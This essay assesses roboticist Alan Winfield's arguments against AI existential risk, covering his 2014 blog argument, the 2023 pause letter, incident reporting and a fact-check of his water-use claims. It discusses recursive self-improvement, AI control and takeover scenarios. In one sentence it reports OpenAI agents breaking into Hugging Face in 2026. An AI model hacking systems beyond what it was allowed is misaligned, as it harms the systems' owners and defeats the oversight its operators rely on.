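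The evidence does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun. People still direct the research and may be responsible for most of the acceleration. But AI now does a measurable part of the work of improving AI without the complete self-knowledge that Winfield thought necessary, and the slowdown he expected hasn't appeared in these figures. His argument doesn't support a claim as strong as "very unlikely." Researchers at the leading companies are more worried about the third step than he was. Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are so uncertain about alignment, or how to get AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

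### Privileging the hypothesis

Winfield's other argument was about attention. He thought that people who worried about superintelligence had fallen for a fallacy called privileging the hypothesis: giving one possibility serious attention before there is enough evidence to single it out from the alternatives. Meanwhile they might neglect risks such as climate change and bioterrorism, to which he added inequality in 2019. (Whether talk of extinction really does distract people is a factual question, which researchers tested later.)

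The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 blog post *Privileging the Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky imagines a murder in a city of a million people, where the police have no clues. One detective suggests that they consider Mortimer Q. Snodgrass, since he could have done it. Narrowing a million people down to one takes about 20 pieces of evidence that each halve the number of suspects, and the detective has none. Once a name is under discussion, people look for facts that fit it, and that person starts to seem like a serious suspect.

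Yudkowsky is also one of the best-known people warning that a superintelligence could kill everyone, so he plainly did not think that his idea ruled out this concern. His view proves nothing by itself, but the example does differ from the AI case. No evidence implicates Snodgrass, whereas by 2014 the worry about superintelligence had a line of argument behind it, from Good in 1965 to Chalmers and Bostrom, and critics could examine its premises. Yudkowsky's detective also needs only a reason to investigate someone, and that reason can be evidence too weak for a court.

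The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had made a similar distinction in *No nonsense* (2013), his reply to another skeptic, David Sumpter. Häggström set out to refute Sumpter's argument against an intelligence explosion, and said he was not trying to show that one was likely. This position is fair but has limits, and Winfield has a point here. Yudkowsky also objects to people who defend an idea by repeating that nobody can disprove it. Some talk of AI doom in 2014 did rest on little more than that, and the more detailed the story (one machine, one sudden takeover), the more evidence it needed.

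### The comparison with faster-than-light travel

To illustrate the fallacy, Winfield asked readers to imagine that someone might invent faster-than-light travel within 100 years. If he then described all the nightmares that could follow from its misuse, they would soon want to forget climate change and stop the research. Later in the article he made the stronger claim that the gap between narrow AI and general intelligence is about as wide as the gap between current spaceflight and practical faster-than-light flight. He thought it might even be wider, because physicists have candidate designs that are consistent with general relativity, such as the Alcubierre drive, whereas nobody has a theory of general intelligence.

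The comparison with faster-than-light travel fails because general intelligence exists. Every human adult has it, so the laws of physics allow it, whereas nobody has observed anything travel faster than light. The Alcubierre drive is a solution to Einstein's equations in which space contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it. It requires a kind and amount of negative energy that no one knows how to produce. A theory that depends on an unobtainable material doesn't bring engineers closer to a working machine than a method that works without a theory.

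AI has also advanced much faster than spacecraft propulsion. The fastest spacecraft, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, has reached about 0.06% of the speed of light, while general-purpose AI has gone from a research ambition to a tool that does part of the research. Winfield could not have known this in 2014, but he did know that companies and universities were putting a lot of work into AI and almost none into faster-than-light engines. In the same article he agreed with Bostrom that "loads of people" were racing to build superintelligent AI. The risk from a technology that many well-funded people are trying to build deserves more attention than the risk from one that almost nobody is working on.

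### Agreement on control

Winfield's position was milder than his headline. He thought people should be "a little worried", or rather cautious and prepared, but also a little optimistic, since part of him would have liked to live in the Culture, the AI-run society of Iain M. Banks's novels. He had heard Bostrom on a *Guardian* podcast distinguish making a superintelligent AI from controlling it, and say that hardly anyone was working on control. "On this I 100% agree," Winfield wrote, and he counted himself among the few who were. In 2010 he had helped to draw up principles for robotics, which he thought applied equally to AI. He also wanted universities and companies to consider requiring ethical approval for robotics and AI research, like the approval scientists need for experiments on people. He did this work partly as insurance against a distant superintelligence, but also because he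 expected the simple robots of the near future to need ethics as well as safety.

He had also begun to build what he called an ethical robot, and described the first results on 30 August. With Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, he gave a small robot a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself and its surroundings that it used to predict the result of each possible next action. If every action left a nearby human equally safe, the robot looked after itself; otherwise it chose the action least dangerous for the human. A second robot stood in for the human and moved towards a hole that it could not detect (a marked square on the floor). The ethical robot intercepted it every time. The researchers then added a second stand-in, and deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two. In 33 runs it rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had time to save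 at least one, but it often started towards the first, detected the second, changed course and reached neither. Winfield did not claim that the robot was ethical in a sense that a philosopher would accept. The experiment showed that a sensible rule for one person can fail badly when there are two, but it did not address Bostrom's control problem, because the robot could not rewrite its rule or resist being switched off.

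## 2017 to 2026: present harms, the pause letter and extinction warnings

In spring 2017 the British Academy held a debate on whether AI poses a threat to society. Winfield's opening statement, published in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), began by describing a 2009 phone call from a journalist, who asked if it surprised him that AI researchers were meeting to discuss robot ethics. Winfield said no, and they agreed that it was a rather dull story. That Sunday the journalist's newspaper ran the headline "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots", and Winfield spent the next couple of days on the radio explaining that scientists did not fear this.

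He told the audience that an out-of-control superintelligence was "a fantasy", perhaps interesting for a conversation in the pub. This was a stronger claim than in 2014, when he had called an AI catastrophe improbable but "not impossible", and he gave no new argument for it. He didn't always put it so strongly that year. In February, BBC Radio 4's *The Life Scientific* (2017) described him as believing that robots would not take over "any time soon", and in October he spoke of "an extraordinarily unlikely event". These claims are not equivalent, because a distant danger, unlike a fantasy, could justify decades of preparation.

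The October remark comes from his interview on the BBC programme HARDtalk. The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could end the human race, and Winfield replied that the bigger danger was "artificial stupidity". According to the BBC's *Prof Winfield* (2017), he wanted people to worry instead about jobs, AI weapons, and standards for driverless cars, care robots and medical diagnosis. The phrase suits a diagnostic system that misses a tumour, but it suits weapons and job losses less well, because an AI can do that kind of harm by working as intended. It also doesn't fit the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because they had to be good at hacking to do so.

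In 2017, Winfield wanted "good old fashioned (and rather dull) safety engineering", the kind that makes washing machines and aircraft safe. He had helped to draft BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots published in 2016, and was leading work on the transparency standard that became IEEE 7001. In his scheme, ethical principles underpin standards, and standards underpin regulation, which makes the standards enforceable. He proposed a regulator for driverless cars, modelled on the one for civil aviation, with its own accident investigators.

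### Why he signed the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Winfield.

Part of the pause letter closely resembles the warnings that Winfield had spent nine years rejecting. It raises the prospect of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and of losing control of civilisation, and it cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a footnote. But the same footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of large language models, and the paragraph about nonhuman minds also mentions propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs. The letter's practical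 demands include new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm, and watermarks to help people distinguish real from synthetic material.

In an interview with his university, UWE Bristol (*Professor of Robot Ethics Alan Winfield shares his views on AI advancements*), Winfield said he had signed the letter because people should be "calling out the dangers". He also thought Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, was right to speak out about AI's dangers, which Hinton had recently left Google to do.

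He was concerned about present dangers. He feared fake text, audio and video, and had seen a report of criminals using an AI-generated voice to convince a family that they had kidnapped the daughter. He expected fake campaign material to erode trust in elections and help unscrupulous politicians. He also mentioned machine-written books that imitate real ones, and the carbon emissions from very large models. He was not worried that the systems were becoming more intelligent than humans or "somehow sentient", because they had "no understanding whatsoever" of their outputs.

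So he supported the letter's demands without sharing all the fears behind them. He had already made some of those demands himself. He had advocated watermarks for years, and he helped write the principles of robotics, under which a robot's machine nature should be transparent. In 2017 he said that people should always be able to discover the reason for any decision an AI makes, a view that doesn't depend on expecting a superintelligence. The letter's complaint that nobody can "understand, predict, or reliably control" the new models fits that view.

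The pause fits his concerns less well. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not ask anyone to withdraw systems already on the market, so criminals could have gone on faking voices during the six months. A pause would have postponed the carbon emissions from training larger models and given regulators some time. Winfield thought that tools for risk assessment, auditing and transparency already existed. He called on OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, none of which paused, to use those tools and prove, "if they can", that their technology was safe.

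His remark about understanding is the weakest part of the interview. If he meant conscious understanding, it has little bearing on how capable or dangerous a machine is, and he had conceded in 2014 that a robot as smart as a human need not be conscious. If he meant grasping information well enough to use it in a new situation, results from 2026 contradict his "whatsoever". GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither could have done so by repeating memorised text. The models' understanding is still unreliable, because they make mistakes on reworded puzzles. Winfield's claim was easier to defend for GPT-4 and its contemporaries, the models he was speaking about, but he used it to dismiss a concern about where the technology was heading.

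### The extinction statement and the Statement on Superintelligence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's name comes first, and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are near the top. Kurzweil, Chalmers and Häggström also signed, as did Marina Jirotka, an Oxford professor who led a project on robot accidents in which Winfield took part. Her signature suggests that someone can work on the safety of ordinary robots and also take extinction seriously.

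Winfield is not among the several hundred signatories the Center displays, although that list may be incomplete. There is also no record of a reply from him. He posted nothing on his blog between May 2022 and February 2024, a period that includes both the letter and the statement.

The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of the statement, whose backers also included Steve Bannon. There is no record of Winfield signing or answering this statement, or commenting on superintelligence in 2026. His silence is not evidence of what he thinks about either statement.

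### Paris and the investigation of accidents

In February 2025 Winfield was one of about 650 people at the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, held in Paris just before a governmental summit. Winfield (2025), in *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*, welcomed a strong consensus in favour of regulation and urgent concern about energy and water. The conference ended with a ten-item call to action. One item included mandatory incident reporting, which he had lobbied for, but he was disappointed that none explicitly mentioned AI's energy use.

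Winfield has developed incident reporting further than any other part of his programme. In about 2017 he and his colleagues proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. They tested the idea by staging accidents. In the first, in April 2022, a volunteer played a man lying injured in his kitchen while his care robot, which should have called for help, wandered aimlessly. Two investigators who had not seen the scenario interviewed the witnesses, some of them unreliable, examined the robot's data, and correctly worked out the robot's role.

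Winfield did not expect companies to adopt such measures by themselves. When he asked in 2018 for examples of good ethical governance, none of the replies named an AI company. In a 2021 talk he compared ethics in AI with quality in British manufacturing, which improved after the 1970s because Japanese competitors made more reliable cars. Winfield argued that the largest AI companies faced no such competitive pressure, so regulation was "both necessary and inevitable". He was still working on standards in March 2026, when he discussed new ones for ethics and transparency on the Robohub podcast *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

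Aviation is a good model for many of the harms Winfield lists, but not for the danger he dismisses. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers then changed the aircraft. Nobody would be left to do this after the catastrophe that Bostrom describes. Reporting smaller incidents could still help prevent it, if weaker systems first fail in ways that reveal the danger and companies act on what they learn. People who fear extinction therefore have as much reason as Winfield to want mandatory reporting.

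### "No" in Swindon

In June 2025 Winfield gave a talk to the Swindon Science Cafe called "AI and why we should all be worried". He described the views of the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute that had organised the pause letter. Tegmark wanted the United States and China each to stop their own companies from building AGI, and to develop safe "tool AI" instead. Winfield then said that there was no existential threat from AI itself, and that he feared "human stupidity much more than artificial intelligence".

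He gave no argument for this answer in the talk beyond repeating his 2014 description of the utopians and doomsayers. The answer also doesn't rule out an AI catastrophe, which could result from human stupidity because people choose what to build, how to train it and what to connect it to. Bostrom's paperclip machine, for example, destroys the world because someone gave it a careless goal.

The rest of the talk was about harm that AI already does. He began with energy, repeating his comparison of AlphaGo with Lee Sedol, then cited a prediction by the researcher Kate Crawford that training generative AI would soon use more energy than a country such as Japan. As he reported it, the prediction is hard to believe, because Japan uses about 17 EJ a year, enough for nearly 50,000 training runs of the size estimated earlier (0.00035 EJ each). It would be much more plausible if it compared the electricity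 use of all the world's data centres with Japan's.

His evidence on labour is stronger. Companies pay people to label images, annotate recordings and watch violent or abusive videos so that others don't have to. Winfield cited reports of panic attacks and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress among these content moderators, who typically earned $28,800 a year when average pay at Facebook was over $250,000. Much of the talk dated from 2019. He also said that AI was creating jobs rather than destroying them, although in 2017 he had put jobs first among his worries. His examples show that AI creates some bad jobs, but he gave no figure for losses, so they don't show that it creates more jobs than it removes.

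For other harms he turned to the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers add press reports. In one case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after reportedly becoming dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. Others involved fake kidnappings and sexual extortion with faked video. A separate database lists court cases in which lawyers relied on rulings that an AI had invented. Winfield called the incident reports the tip of the iceberg, which is probably right, because many victims never reach a journalist. But press reports can't show how common each harm is or whether it is growing faster than the use of AI.

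### Half a litre of water

Winfield also told the Swindon audience that each interaction with ChatGPT uses around half a litre of water. He took this from a news article about *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that training GPT-3 could evaporate 700,000 litres of fresh water. He reported the training figure correctly but got the figure per interaction wrong. In The Markup's *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023), one of the researchers explained that half a litre covers a conversation of roughly 20 to 50 questions and answers. Each question and answer therefore uses 10 to 25 millilitres, so Winfield's figure is 20 to 50 times too high. A later paper, *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), gives a similar range of half a litre for 10 to 50 medium-length responses.

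Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 millilitres of water in May 2025. Winfield's half litre is about 1,900 times as much. *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out that Google counted only the water that cools its data centres, not the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. The same assessment puts the total for training GPT-3 at 5.4 million litres, nearly eight times the amount used on site. If the ratio were similar for Gemini, a prompt would use about 2 millilitres, which is still a 250th of Winfield's figure.

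One published estimate is close to Winfield's number. Fortune's *How much water does AI use?* reports a calculation by *The Washington Post* and the University of California, Riverside, that GPT-4 used 519 millilitres of water to write a 100-word email. The estimates cover different models and amounts of text, and efficiency has improved quickly. Google says it cut emissions per median prompt by a factor of 44 in one year. Half a litre was almost certainly much too high for an ordinary short question in 2025. Long tasks use more than the median prompt, so no single figure fits every interaction.

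A small amount of water per prompt can still add up to a serious local problem. Li and colleagues cited a projection that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water worldwide in 2027, though plants return much of the water they withdraw. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, the American West and Southwest have roughly 20% of the country's servers but account for around 70% of the industry's scarcity-adjusted water footprint. Fewer than a third of data-centre operators measure how efficiently they use water. Winfield's demand that companies be honest about their resource use is therefore still justified, even though his own number was wrong.

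### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In 2014 Winfield worried that fear of the singularity would draw attention away from risks such as climate change. By 2023 many critics were saying that this fear drew attention away from AI's present harms. The editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The paper *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes their editorial.

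Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. The first experiment asked what AI was capable of causing. The second asked how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter, and the third asked all three questions.

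Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

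One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. A small distraction effect remains possible, but the evidence for a large one is poor.

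The experiments measured what people felt after reading a few headlines, so they don't show the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget, so either might neglect present harms even if the public stays worried about them. Hoes and Gilardi's main results also concern harms from AI, so they don't test Winfield's 2014 worry about climate change.

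Evidence about money and lawmakers is thinner, and most of it comes from the months after the warnings of spring 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme risks. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. Neither case shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction, but both count against the idea that it left no room for anything else.

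The best example in Winfield's favour is the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The government said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. That division is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but ministers and journalists still spent most of a prominent meeting on the more speculative dangers.

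Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support the view that alarmist reporting often follows existential themes. The research describes the content of alarmist articles, but it doesn't establish that they replaced articles about fraud or bias. The effect on readers may also be short-lived. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for campaigning organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, Winfield's subjects are better for winning public support for regulation, whichever danger is greater.

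Winfield's experience in 2023 is slight evidence against the distraction claim. He told UWE Bristol he was pleased that Hinton and the letter's signatories had "shone a spotlight" on AI. The letter's warning about the loss of human control attracted some of that attention, and Winfield used the attention to talk about fraud, elections and carbon.
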